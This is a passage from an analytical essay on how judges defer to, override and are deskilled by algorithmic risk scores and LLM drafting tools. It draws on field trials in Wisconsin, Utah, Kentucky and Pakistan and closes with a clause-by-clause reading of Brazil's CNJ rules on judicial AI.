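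The last row shows why Imai and colleagues could report little overall effect on decisions. Judges required cash bail about as often as before, but somewhat more often for people for whom the formula recommended it and somewhat less often for others. There were also hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. Comparing only overall bail rates would not reveal these changes.

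It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because a court never learns whether a person who had to post bail would have returned without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment offers a way around it, because the two groups should contain roughly the same share of people who would return on a signature bond. If a smaller share of one group received a signature bond and returned, a larger share of that group must have faced needless bail.

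In the preliminary counts for missed court dates, for example, 51.6% of everyone in the group received a signature bond and returned to court when the score was hidden, and 23.1% received one and did not return. With the score shown, the figures were 51.1% and 23.3%. Needless bail thus rose by about half a percentage point and mistaken releases by about a fifth of a point. Together, these errors rose by less than one point, far too little to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, likewise find that the score did not change the rate of wrong decisions.

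That small rise does not show that nobody relied on the score too much, because its margin of error, calculated from the same counts, is about seven points either way. Errors would have risen by 5.6 points if every move towards the score had been a mistake, and fallen by 5.6 if every move had been a correction. The trial rules out a large effect on accuracy, but it cannot exclude either of these possibilities or an even mixture of the two.

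The judges who overrode the score had reason to, because following its recommendations automatically would have led to more wrong decisions about missed court dates and violent crime than the judges made, mostly through unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested an LLM in place of the judge, and it too did worse than the judges.

### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 people in the analysis. Judges made the first decision on bail from paper files, without a hearing or lawyers. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever they found if they searched the person's record. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, they also had the score.

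Without the score, the Utah judges' decisions matched its recommendation in about 42% of cases, compared with 70% in Dane County, Wisconsin. With the score, the Utah judges' decisions matched in about 48%. The gap between 42% and 70% has nothing to do with deference, because neither group of judges had seen a recommendation in those cases. It comes from local habits and the local formulas. The formula's recommendations were harsher than judges' decisions in Wisconsin and much more lenient than those in Utah, so comparing the two agreement rates would measure how strict the judges are.

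Showing judges the score, on the other hand, had an effect of about six percentage points in both places. In Utah it also raised the overall share of people whom judges released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%. Where the formula recommended release, judges agreed in roughly 20% of cases when they could not see the recommendation and 28% when they could, so they still rejected more than seven in ten of the release recommendations they saw.

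The Utah trial may understate the score's effect because the same judges decided cases with and without it. A judge who sees hundreds of scores may learn which factors lead to a favorable score and apply that knowledge to cases without one. This would make decisions in the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the allocation of cases among judges can change the effect a trial measures.

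### What happens over time, and who overrides well

Judges' reliance on a tool can fade over time, although people often fear that it will grow with habit. Virginia's sentencing commission introduced a risk tool in July 2002 to help judges identify low-risk people with felony convictions and keep them out of prison, according to *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges at first changed their sentencing in response to the tool and later relied on it less.

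Judges also departed from the tool systematically. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that they were lenient to young people, who have high risk scores because age is a strong predictor of reoffending. Many judges presumably see youth as a reason for mercy whatever the predicted risk. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the tool strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison, but there would have been slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young.

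Not all of the departures were lenient. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that the same study found age, marital status, employment and race to be predictors of departure. The first three were associated with lighter sentences, while race was associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. When judges in Virginia overrode the tool, they exercised their own judgment, which seems to have included their own bias.

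This kind of evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because other things in a court system also change from year to year. Researchers can at least build a baseline from earlier records. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* looked at the cases in which Virginia's judges went below the sentencing guidelines before the tool was introduced, which gives some idea of how lenient they would have been without it.

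Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether judges who override a recommendation have information the algorithm lacks. They used the random assignment of cases, which should give each judge a similar mix of defendants, so a difference in how many later commit misconduct is likely to come from the judges' choices. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

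The researchers then searched the case reports for details the algorithm had not used, to see what the better judges were responding to. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups used information from outside the tool, but they relied on different facts. The sample of 62 judges is small, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere. If it does, a court that wants good overrides should care more about which facts lead its judges to depart from the tool than about how often they do so.

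### The case for "at most modest effects"

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from laboratory experiments as well as the field studies that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentences. In one experiment, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than the algorithm, a clear case of under-reliance.

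For risk scores this conclusion is sound, although "modest" could describe a wide range of effects. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which the use of risk tools was associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If courts would otherwise have jailed 40 of every 100 people, that ratio implies they would jail about 30 with the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, but ten fewer people jailed in every hundred does not seem small. A better reason to discount it is that Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias.

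The review also says that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that Virginia's experience should calm fears of automation bias. The studies do not support conclusions this strong. Frequent overrides show that judges do not follow the tool blindly, but not how often they defer to it when it is wrong and they would have been right. In the 100-case example, a judge could override 25 recommendations and still defer to the tool in nine of the 12 cases of this kind. The Dane County trial came closest to measuring this, but its result is compatible with either no over-reliance or a fair amount.

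Agreement figures are easy to misread. The review reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table, 70% is the agreement rate for cases in which the judge had not seen it.

There are also reasons to expect this technology to have small effects. One measure of a risk tool's quality is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend, or miss court, as a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six American bail tools. Such tools provide real information, but mostly about age and criminal record, which a judge can usually see without them.

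Other advice can also limit a score's influence on a judge. In a 1975 study of bail by Ebbesen and Konecni, judges said they weighed many factors, but their decisions relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Where judges rely this heavily on the prosecutor, adding a computer's score may change little, and judges without software are less independent than a comparison with judges who use it suggests.

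*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports similarly muted effects across field studies, but notes a complication from Brayne and Christin's ethnographic work in a police department and a criminal court. Professionals there resisted the tools, and where the tools became established, discretion moved to less visible parts of the organisation. A study of judges' final decisions alone would miss that shift.

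### Judges with a chatbot

Much less is known about judges and LLMs. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the main experiment, for which the researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT for trial judges in Pakistan. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, with footnotes that let judges open the sources. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received the chatbot and six evening lectures on using it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course.

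Access to the chatbot by itself changed rather little. Judges with the specific training wrote about 212 prompts each, while those with only the general course wrote about 25. The estimates also imply that courts closed 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average, at the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of a district's participating judges had both the chatbot and the training. This estimate comes from comparing districts, with one year of data after the rollout.

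The researchers found no sign that working faster had lowered quality. Appeals per thousand closed cases fell by less than 1%. They also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training, without labels showing which was which. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of pairs for judges with the chatbot and the specific training, compared with 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices 70.6% of the time, only slightly less often than they agreed with each other. This somewhat eases the concern about having a model mark text that a related model helped to write.

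These productivity results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about deference because the trial did not measure how often judges adopted a wrong answer. The dismissal of Marina's claim would pass both of the trial's quality checks. She may never learn that page 143 mattered, so she may not appeal, and a model or lawyer comparing written opinions cannot see that the e-mail is missing. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine how often higher courts reverse the decisions, because appeals may take several years.

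The chat logs are more direct evidence of deference. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the result and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges handed over part of the decision, asking the model to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. Some judges therefore do ask a chatbot to do part of the judging, but the logs do not show what they did with the replies, and a fifth of prompts may not mean a fifth of cases.

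Training moved judges away from open legal questions, where chatbots are prone to inventing things, and towards improving text and summarising, which the researchers regard as suitable, low-risk uses. That seems right for improving text, since the judge knows what he meant to say. But omissions in a summary are easy to miss, so the training may have replaced errors that a court can catch with less noticeable ones.

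*How do judges use generative AI*, in ABA Journal, reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order rested on fake case law. This case and the withdrawn rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi show that judges sometimes over-rely on generated text, but not how often. All three cases came to light because someone looked up what the ruling said and found that it was wrong or did not exist, so they are the kind of error that is easiest to discover.

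### From scores to drafts

The research on scores is useful for studying LLM drafts mainly because of its methods. If a study claims that judges follow an LLM's drafts in 90% of cases, it also needs to show how often they would have reached the same result alone, which could easily be 85% in repetitive consumer claims with settled law. Researchers also need to break down the average effect, because the Dane County score changed who faced bail without changing the overall bail rate.

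The size of the effect found for scores does not carry over to drafts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review, and a draft differs from a score in ways that probably matter. Even in Utah, where there was no hearing, the judge could compare the score with the officer's account. A judge who has read only the tool's summary has no independent information to check its draft against. To depart from the draft, he also has to find reasons and write them out, whereas a Utah judge could reject a recommendation by selecting a different option on a screen.

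On balance, drafts seem likely to draw more deference than scores do, but this is a guess from how the tools work, and the Pakistani trial neither supports nor refutes it. Judges may be harder to impress with a draft, because it shows its reasoning and they know far more about legal argument than about statistics. They may therefore notice a bad argument much more readily than a bad number. That would not help Marina, whose draft is well argued from an incomplete set of facts.

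As a tool becomes more accurate, over-reliance on it becomes harder to measure. Judges ignored the PSA partly because it was often wrong. JudgeGPT ran on models that newer ones have long surpassed, and as drafts improve, judges will follow them more and will usually be right to. In the 100-case example, 12 cases can reveal over-reliance. Estimating its rate to within ten points requires about 100 such cases, and therefore about 800 decisions. If the tool were right in 95 cases and the judge alone were right in three of the other five, only those three could reveal over-reliance, and the same estimate would require more than 3,000 decisions.

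A cheaper way is to plant the errors. Researchers could give some judges only the file from a closed or invented case, and give others the same file with a draft that omits the decisive document. If 70% of the first group decided for Marina and only 40% of the second did, the draft would have misled at least 30 of every 70 judges who could have decided the case correctly without it.

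## Agency: authorship, the cost of departing and the decline of skill

A judge has agency when he can decide a case for reasons he holds and could decide it differently. Epistemic independence concerns where his beliefs come from, and he can lose either while keeping the other. Suppose two judges, Costa and Lima, each receive the draft that dismisses Marina's claim for lack of proof that her internet provider received her notice.

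Costa opens the file, finds the e-mail on page 143 and sees that Marina should win. But he is behind on his monthly target and rewriting the judgment would take an hour, so he signs the draft. Lima has no target and plenty of time. She reads the half-page summary, thinks about it, finds the draft's argument clumsy and writes a dismissal in her own words because she believes Marina has no proof. Costa has epistemic independence but gives up much of his agency, while Lima keeps her agency but bases her belief about the proof on an incomplete summary.

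Marina loses in both cases, but a different change would have helped her in each. Costa already knows what is in the file, so he needs a lower target or a quicker way to correct a draft. A lower target would not help Lima, who needs to see page 143.

Nobody forced Costa to sign, and he deserves blame for choosing his statistics over Marina. But agency is a matter of degree, and a judge has less of it when deciding otherwise is harder. Targets put pressure on judges long before courts had this software. The draft changes how much work each result takes. When Costa had to write every judgment himself, dismissing a claim like Marina's took about as long as granting it. With a finished draft, he can dismiss it with a click, while granting it still takes an hour.

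### Competence and authenticity

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) give a fuller account of what people can lose when they use AI to help them decide. Most earlier work on AI and autonomy looked at the people affected by decisions, such as job applicants or prisoners seeking parole. Buijsman and colleagues study the person deciding and name two conditions for autonomy. Competence is the ability to make informed judgments in one's field. Authenticity means that the values behind one's decisions are one's own. Both can vary by domain, so a judge might lose autonomy in sentencing but keep it in contract disputes.

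Competence includes metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and sense when to look harder. Other technologies often help with this because their failures are visible. MRI staff can see when a patient stops holding their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be bad. AI tools seldom give such signs. Lima's summary reads as smoothly without the e-mail as it would with it, so nothing prompts her to open the file. Buijsman and colleagues would therefore say that she has lost some autonomy, even though she decided freely. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it covers both her problem and Costa's, and a court that wants to fix either has to distinguish them.

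On this account, authenticity requires more than agreeing with one's current values. A person must at least be able to notice when their values change, because otherwise they cannot judge whether the change fits who they are. Buijsman and colleagues worry that AI tools change people's values without their noticing. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an LLM that the researchers had slanted for or against social media. These people tended to write posts that matched the slant, and to express the same view when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it did not.

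In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with a biased AI assistant and made errors in line with its bias. After the researchers took the assistant away, they still made more errors than a group that had never had it. The researchers tested them without it only once, soon afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

Something similar could happen to Lima if she spent two years with a tool whose drafts award low sums for distress. She might come to regard 2,000 reais as a normal award and defend it sincerely. Her court could find out fairly easily by comparing her awards from before and after it introduced the tool. Comparing them with the awards of colleagues who did not use it would help show whether something else had caused the change. If she saw the drift and still thought 2,000 reais was right, the value would be hers on this account.

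Authenticity is an odd standard for judges, however. They absorb attitudes from colleagues, textbooks and the lawyers who appear before them, often without noticing, and few people think this makes their decisions inauthentic. The parties also don't always benefit from a judge's own values. When judges in Virginia overrode a risk tool, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, and any bias behind this may have been entirely their own. Parties are entitled to a judge who decides for reasons that the law allows and that the judge would defend in public, and an authentic judge can fail to meet that standard.

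Costa is harder to fit into the account because he is competent, he knows the draft is wrong, and his values have not changed. Buijsman and colleagues treat pressure like his as a harm that comes from the system around the tool. In courts, that pressure may matter more than either of their two conditions.

### Who writes the reasons

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and a tool can now write them. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, examines how this affects the duty, which in Europe is part of the right to a fair trial. She distinguishes a formal duty, which a judge meets by giving reasons of any quality, from a substantial one, which requires detailed and robust reasons. A judge who uses an LLM can meet a formal duty with almost no effort. Brazil's article 489 requires much more, but the draft in Marina's case appears to satisfy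 it as well.

According to Hendrickx, how much harm this does depends on how the judge uses the text. Copying it whole is the worst case, and using parts of it in a judgment the judge largely writes is much less of a problem. In 2023 an Indian judge asked ChatGPT for a summary of the case law on bail while refusing bail to a man accused of assault and murder. He said that it had not helped him decide. Hendrickx replies that it may have influenced him without his knowing, which is hard to dispute, since neither his written reasons nor his memory could show whether it did.

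Judges' stated reasons sometimes differed from their real ones long before LLMs. Some judges decide on a hunch and look for an argument afterwards, and legal scholars disagree about whether judges must disclose the reasons that actually moved them. A difference between stated and real reasons is therefore not enough to condemn a tool. But before LLMs, a judge had to work to find an argument for a hunch, and sometimes discovered in the process that there was no good one.

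For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three one-hour discussions with 12 judges in the United Kingdom. Five sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court. Most of the Supreme Court judges said they write their judgments themselves. One said an assistant might prepare a chronology or analyse the cases, but the judge then goes to the individual documents and the cases.

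*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen on the same discussions, includes a judge's remark that the first paper left out: a critical part of writing "the clever bit of a judgement" is thinking through the result in a human way. On this view, a judge who hands over the writing also hands over part of the deciding. A judge who has decided to dismiss Marina's claim, and has to type that nothing in the file proves receipt, may stop at that sentence and wonder whether she has checked. She is less likely to stop if the sentence has already been written for her.

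By contrast, according to Williams, a committee of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics advised the New York courts that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should check the output independently before relying on it. This suits a judge like Dezem in São Paulo, who reads the file and decides before he asks a chatbot to write anything. It is harder to apply when the draft comes first, because the judge then sees the result and the reasons for it together and may never form an independent judgment.

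Judges who give reasons also commit themselves to those reasons. Hendrickx draws on philosophical work that says human explanations have a "self-regulative feature", meaning that people who explain a decision can then use the explanation to guide their own conduct. If Lima writes that a screenshot from a company's own records is weak evidence, she has a reason to treat such screenshots the same way in later cases, and lawyers can quote her words back to her. If a tool drafts that sentence and she only signs it, she may not remember it.

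A court could set up a tool to give the same reason in every similar case, and the tool might well be more consistent than Lima. Consistency is valuable to the parties, but here it would come from whoever configured the tool. No judge would have thought the reason through, and if it turned out to be bad, perhaps none would feel responsible for abandoning it.

### A recommendation as a shield

The most detailed evidence on the cost of departing from a tool comes from bail hearings. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that separated risk scores, which are predictions, from recommendations about how judges should act on them. Courts usually introduce the two together.

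Kentucky courts already had risk predictions for defendants before the state's bail law changed in 2011. Within a day of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer would phone a judge, describe the case and the defendant, and perhaps mention a risk level. The level came from a 24-point checklist, on which 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to go home. In June 2011, state law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same.

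Albright's study suggests that the new recommendation did more than tell judges how risky people were, because it changed decisions even when judges already knew the risk level. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants as the control group. Decisions to release people without money bail rose by 50% among those at low or moderate risk. Part of that increase may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, though Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. These increases are relative, so if judges had released 20 of every 100 such people without money bail, they would now release 26 to 28.

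Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the checklist's risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so judges learned nothing new from the risk level. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. Judges can make two kinds of mistake about bail, and the public sees only one of them. If a judge lets someone go home and that person commits a crime, everyone can see that the decision turned out badly. If the judge keeps someone in jail needlessly, nobody finds out. In Albright's model, the judge weighs the expected blame for each choice and requires money bail when

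chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct.

Suppose that half of the people who must post money stay in jail because they cannot pay, and that the judge gives detaining someone a weight of 1 and the blame for a release that goes wrong a weight of 4. Requiring money bail then has an expected weight of 0.5, so he requires it whenever the chance of misconduct times 4 is more than 0.5, which means a chance above 12.5%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, so that the judge can say he followed its recommendation if a release goes wrong. If this halves the weight of the blame to 2, he requires money bail only above 25%. A defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct now goes home without posting money, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for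 a lenient choice may now go to the legislature.

The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may have thought that a recommendation from an elected legislature deserved some weight. A recommendation could also change judges' preferences directly, as in a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess that Albright cites. A judge might start to care less about a given risk because the state has labelled it acceptable. All three explanations would have led to more releases in Kentucky.

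The evidence that departing from a recommendation exposes a judge to blame is weaker still, because it is anecdotal. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and one complaint was that the bail did not match the risk assessment. In New York, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's judges could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk", so paperwork cannot explain much of the effect. A judge who departs from an LLM's draft might feel the same fear of blame and would also have to rewrite the judgment.

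People in other professions can face much worse consequences than judges for departing from software's advice. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, which uses a patient's history of medication purchases to predict whether someone who asks for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can be labelled as overprescribers, and risk losing their licences or being prosecuted. The history can include painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. Even a doctor who knows this, and so has better information than the software, has a strong reason to follow it.

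The recommendation may have given some of Kentucky's judges more agency and others less. A judge who thought most defendants should go home before trial, but feared losing the next election, gained agency because the recommendation protected him from blame for doing what he already believed was right. A judge who still thought money bail was necessary, but stopped requiring it because he would have to defend himself, lost some. The study cannot show how many judges were of each kind. A recommendation to detain would instead protect severe judges from blame and expose lenient ones to it.

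The recommendation also depended on a choice about how much risk to accept, which no checklist could make. About 90% of defendants counted as low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched what judges were already doing would have applied to people with fewer than 4 points, rather than fewer than 14. The predictions are identical under either rule. The legislature chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, and it was entitled to do so. But a judge who treats "release without money bail" as a finding about the defendant has let someone else decide how much risk is acceptable. In Marina's case, the draft also contains a standard for how much proof of receipt is enough, and quite possibly nobody chose it.

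None of this requires sophisticated software. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a calculation. People sometimes miscalculated, and the researchers used these mistakes as a natural experiment. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentence.

An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because Albright counts first decisions about money bail, and a person who can afford bail goes home either way. Other judges or later hearings may also change the outcome. The brief also found that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Some judges therefore either saw no drawback to departing from them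 or were willing to accept it, which an average effect does not show.

### Skills that judges stop using

A judge who could no longer work without a tool would lose agency in a more lasting way, because a lower target or a kinder public would not restore it. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish two possible losses, skill at the task and confidence in one's own judgment. After some years of using summaries, Costa might find the e-mail on page 143 and decide that the tool must have had a good reason to leave it out. He would have lost confidence in his own reading of the file, even though he could still read it well enough to find the e-mail.

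Both losses have been reported in other professions, but the evidence is not very strong. In a study by Wessel, finance professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. A review by Sutton and colleagues describes doctors who became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on decision aids, and auditors who had worked mainly with support software and did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. The finance professionals were judging themselves, and people are not good at noticing what they have forgotten. The evidence on auditors is more convincing because they were tested, but firms that depend on software may also train their staff differently, which could explain the worse results. All of this work is also too old to support many conclusions about current LLMs.

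In a study by Darvishi and colleagues, students who reviewed each other's work gave more specific and relevant comments with an AI tool's help. When the researchers removed the tool, the comments became shorter and more generic. Almost anyone does worse when help disappears, so the change would show lost skill only if the students ended up worse than similar students who never had the tool. Buijsman and colleagues accept that the study may not show deskilling as such.

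A different study, by Candelon and colleagues, found that the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when an LLM wrote the first draft of a report than when they wrote it themselves. The effect was immediate, and stronger models may have reduced it since 2023. It is still a useful warning about drafts, because the consultants could change anything and evidently did not change enough.

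None of these studies tested judges. Virginia's sentencing records cover several years, but they show how closely judges followed a risk tool, not how well they would have decided without it. A trial like the one in Pakistan could help measure that. At the end, researchers could take the chatbot away for a week, give every judge the same unfamiliar file, and see whether those who had used it most were more likely to miss the decisive document than those who had never had it.

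The British judges in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* described how the loss might happen. One spoke of browsing through case papers and coming across something that does not fit, which a person who reads only the tool's summary would miss. Another was concerned that quite junior judges who use AI to produce model answers never practise the skills they need to criticise those answers. Several valued the work of judicial assistants partly because it trains the assistants.

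The worry about junior judges seems more serious. An experienced judge may not need much practice to keep a skill, and at Brazil's average of 2,366 closed cases a year, a judge who read the whole file in only a tenth of cases would still read more than 230. But a judge who worked mostly from summaries before joining the bench might never have learned what a tool tends to leave out. This is a guess about how legal skill works, and these studies contain no figures that would test it.

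Not every lost skill matters. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic, and Buijsman and colleagues make a similar point about programmers who write less code by hand. Judges could probably forget how to format a citation without harming the parties. Losing the ability to find facts would matter, because a judge without it cannot tell when a tool has found facts badly.

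AI might also make the job less attractive. Lawyers who become High Court judges usually take a large pay cut, and one judge warned that they would stop applying if AI removed the intellectual challenge. Judges in the groups described the satisfaction of following footnotes and solving a puzzle. Courts need good lawyers to want the job, though judges' enjoyment alone would hardly justify refusing useful software.

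### Time for the hard parts

Judges also spend a lot of time on work that needs little judgment, and a tool that took it over could leave them more agency in decisions where judgment matters. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) argues that there is a strong case for AI where the British system is under most pressure, with delays in courts and tribunals, overstretched legal aid and many people who get no legal help. Buijsman and colleagues accept the general principle that people often give up autonomy in a small task to gain more in a larger one.

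Several of the British judges wanted this exchange. One complained that English judgments are too long because three quarters of each consists of the facts, the statutes, the case law and the arguments, and hoped that AI would write those parts and leave the judge to add the decision. Another suggested that if AI helped with other tasks, judges might have more time for the social side of the job. One was certain that AI would save 10% of working time if it read the paperwork, summarised it briefly and suggested the right answer.

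Lima came to dismiss Marina's claim by following that last proposal. How safe it is depends a good deal on the court. An appeal judge usually receives facts that another judge has already found, so setting them out again is mostly tedious. In a county court, finding the facts is the main part of the job, and the judges who discussed this work were firm that humans should do it. But county courts also have the most cases and would save the most time with a tool that summarises files, so they are the most likely to hand over fact-finding, even though losing it would harm them most.

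Twelve judges are too few to represent a judiciary. Eleven of them sat in the higher courts and only one in a county court, where the pressure to use such tools is probably greatest. They were also giving opinions of AI, and several had tried it only a little. Their disagreements are more informative than a count of their opinions would be.

A judge can also use a tool to test a decision without letting it write one. Hendrickx suggests a "virtual sparring partner" that criticises the judge's reasoning. Her example is an American appeals judge in a robbery case who asked ChatGPT what "physically restrained" ordinarily means and used the answers to challenge his own reading. Such a tool might have helped Lima if it had had the file and she had asked it for evidence against her conclusion. According to one British judge, AI also has the advantage of not sharing the judge's confirmation bias,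 because it has not been told what answer the judge expects. A judge who submits her reasoning for criticism loses that advantage, so it would be wise to ask for the evidence on both sides before revealing a view.

Who controls the saved time determines whether it goes to hard cases. In the Pakistani trial, the estimates imply that courts closed more cases after judges received the chatbot and training, so at least some of the time probably went into clearing the queue. A shorter queue helps people waiting for a judgment and is a good reason to buy software, but it does not make it easier for a judge to disagree with a draft.

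Suppose Costa decides 40 cases in a 40-hour week, and a tool saves him 15 minutes on each. If his target stays at 40, he has ten hours left over, enough to rewrite Marina's judgment and nine others. If the court raises his target to 53 because he now works faster, he has no spare hour in which to correct the draft.

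## The Brazilian rule, clause by clause

Article 17 of the CNJ's *Resolução No 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020) is a single sentence. It requires an "intelligent system" to ensure the autonomy of its internal users, a group that includes court staff as well as judges. In a close translation, the system must use models that:

- provide "increment, and not restriction" (item I);
- allow "the revision of the proposed decision and of the data used to prepare it", without "any kind of binding" to the AI's solution (item II).

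The rule covers the state, federal and labour courts, where most Brazilians' cases begin. The CNJ has no authority over the Supreme Federal Court, so the rule does not apply to Victor, that court's tool for matching appeals with legal issues.

### What article 17 required

Article 17 places its duty on the system. Since software cannot have duties, in practice the rule applies to the people who design, buy and configure it. A court would breach the article by installing a tool whose drafts nobody could edit. A judge who signed every draft unread would not breach it, but might well breach the duty to assess the evidence under article 371 of the procedural code.

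Item I is oddly worded because "increment" has no object, but since the sentence is about autonomy, it most naturally means that a tool should increase the user's autonomy. A search tool that finds good precedents for both sides gives a judge more ways to decide, while one that finds them only for the company gives her fewer. This is a demanding standard if read strictly, because a tool that left her autonomy unchanged would fail it.

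The Portuguese word *revisão* in item II can mean looking something over or changing it. Marina's judge needs to be able to do both. If he noticed that the summary left out page 143 but could not correct the draft, he would have to discard it and start again.

The last part of item II means that a judge has no duty to follow the tool. She must still apply a binding precedent that the tool finds, but that duty comes from the precedent and would be the same if a clerk had found it. "Any kind of binding" also seems to cover more than legal duties. If a court required judges to justify in writing every departure from a draft, but never an acceptance, it would arguably bind them to the draft even though no statute did.

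Article 19 of the same resolution required courts choosing the technique for a tool that helps write decisions to use, as their main criterion, whether the tool could explain the steps that led to its result. A court should therefore have chosen a transparent tool over a somewhat more accurate but opaque one. Article 8 also called for a satisfactory explanation, auditable by a human authority, of any proposed decision.

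Article 23 discouraged predictive models in criminal cases. It also said that tools for checking whether a defendant is a repeat offender must not point to a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached without them. The aim is humane, but nobody could check compliance in a single case, because nobody can observe what the judge would have decided without the tool.

The preamble states that Brazil had no specific rules on the governance of AI, and it cites a European ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, adopted in 2018 by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. One of the charter's principles is that users should control the tools, and the CNJ titled the chapter containing article 17 "user control". Article 17 therefore probably draws on the charter, although the resolution does not say so. The 2025 resolution keeps the chapter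 title but no longer cites the charter.

### What article 32 changed

The CNJ's full council approved a replacement for the 2020 resolution on 18 February 2025. Its *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) took effect in July, 120 days after publication, and repealed the earlier one. Courts had twelve months from publication, until 2026, to adapt the tools they were already developing or using.

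| | Article 17 (2020) | Article 32 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool should increase | Not stated, presumably autonomy | Efficiency, precision and quality of the work |
| Limit on the tool | No "restriction" | Must not limit users' capacity to act |
| What users can review | The proposed decision and its data | The generated content and its data, in detail, plus the AI's premises and method |
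| Correction | Only implied by "revision" | Guaranteed |
| Binding effect | None of any kind | None of any kind |
| Final authority | Not mentioned | The system may never restrict or replace that of internal users |

Most of these changes strengthen the user's position. The guarantee of "corrections or adjustments" settles the doubt about *revisão*. The change from "proposed decision" to "generated content" matters even more. A half-page summary does not propose a decision, so a court could have argued that article 17 gave nobody a right to revise the summary. Article 32 clearly covers summaries, which is where the error in Marina's case began.

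Item I, however, is arguably weaker than before. In 2020 the tool had to increase something, most naturally the user's autonomy. Now it has to increase efficiency, precision and quality, but only has to avoid limiting what users can do. A tool that doubled a judge's output and left her no freer would satisfy article 32 of the 2025 rules but fail a strict reading of article 17 of the 2020 rules. The definition of a user changed in the same direction, from someone with a right to control the system to someone who exercises control over its functions, subject to regulation or limits set by the courts.

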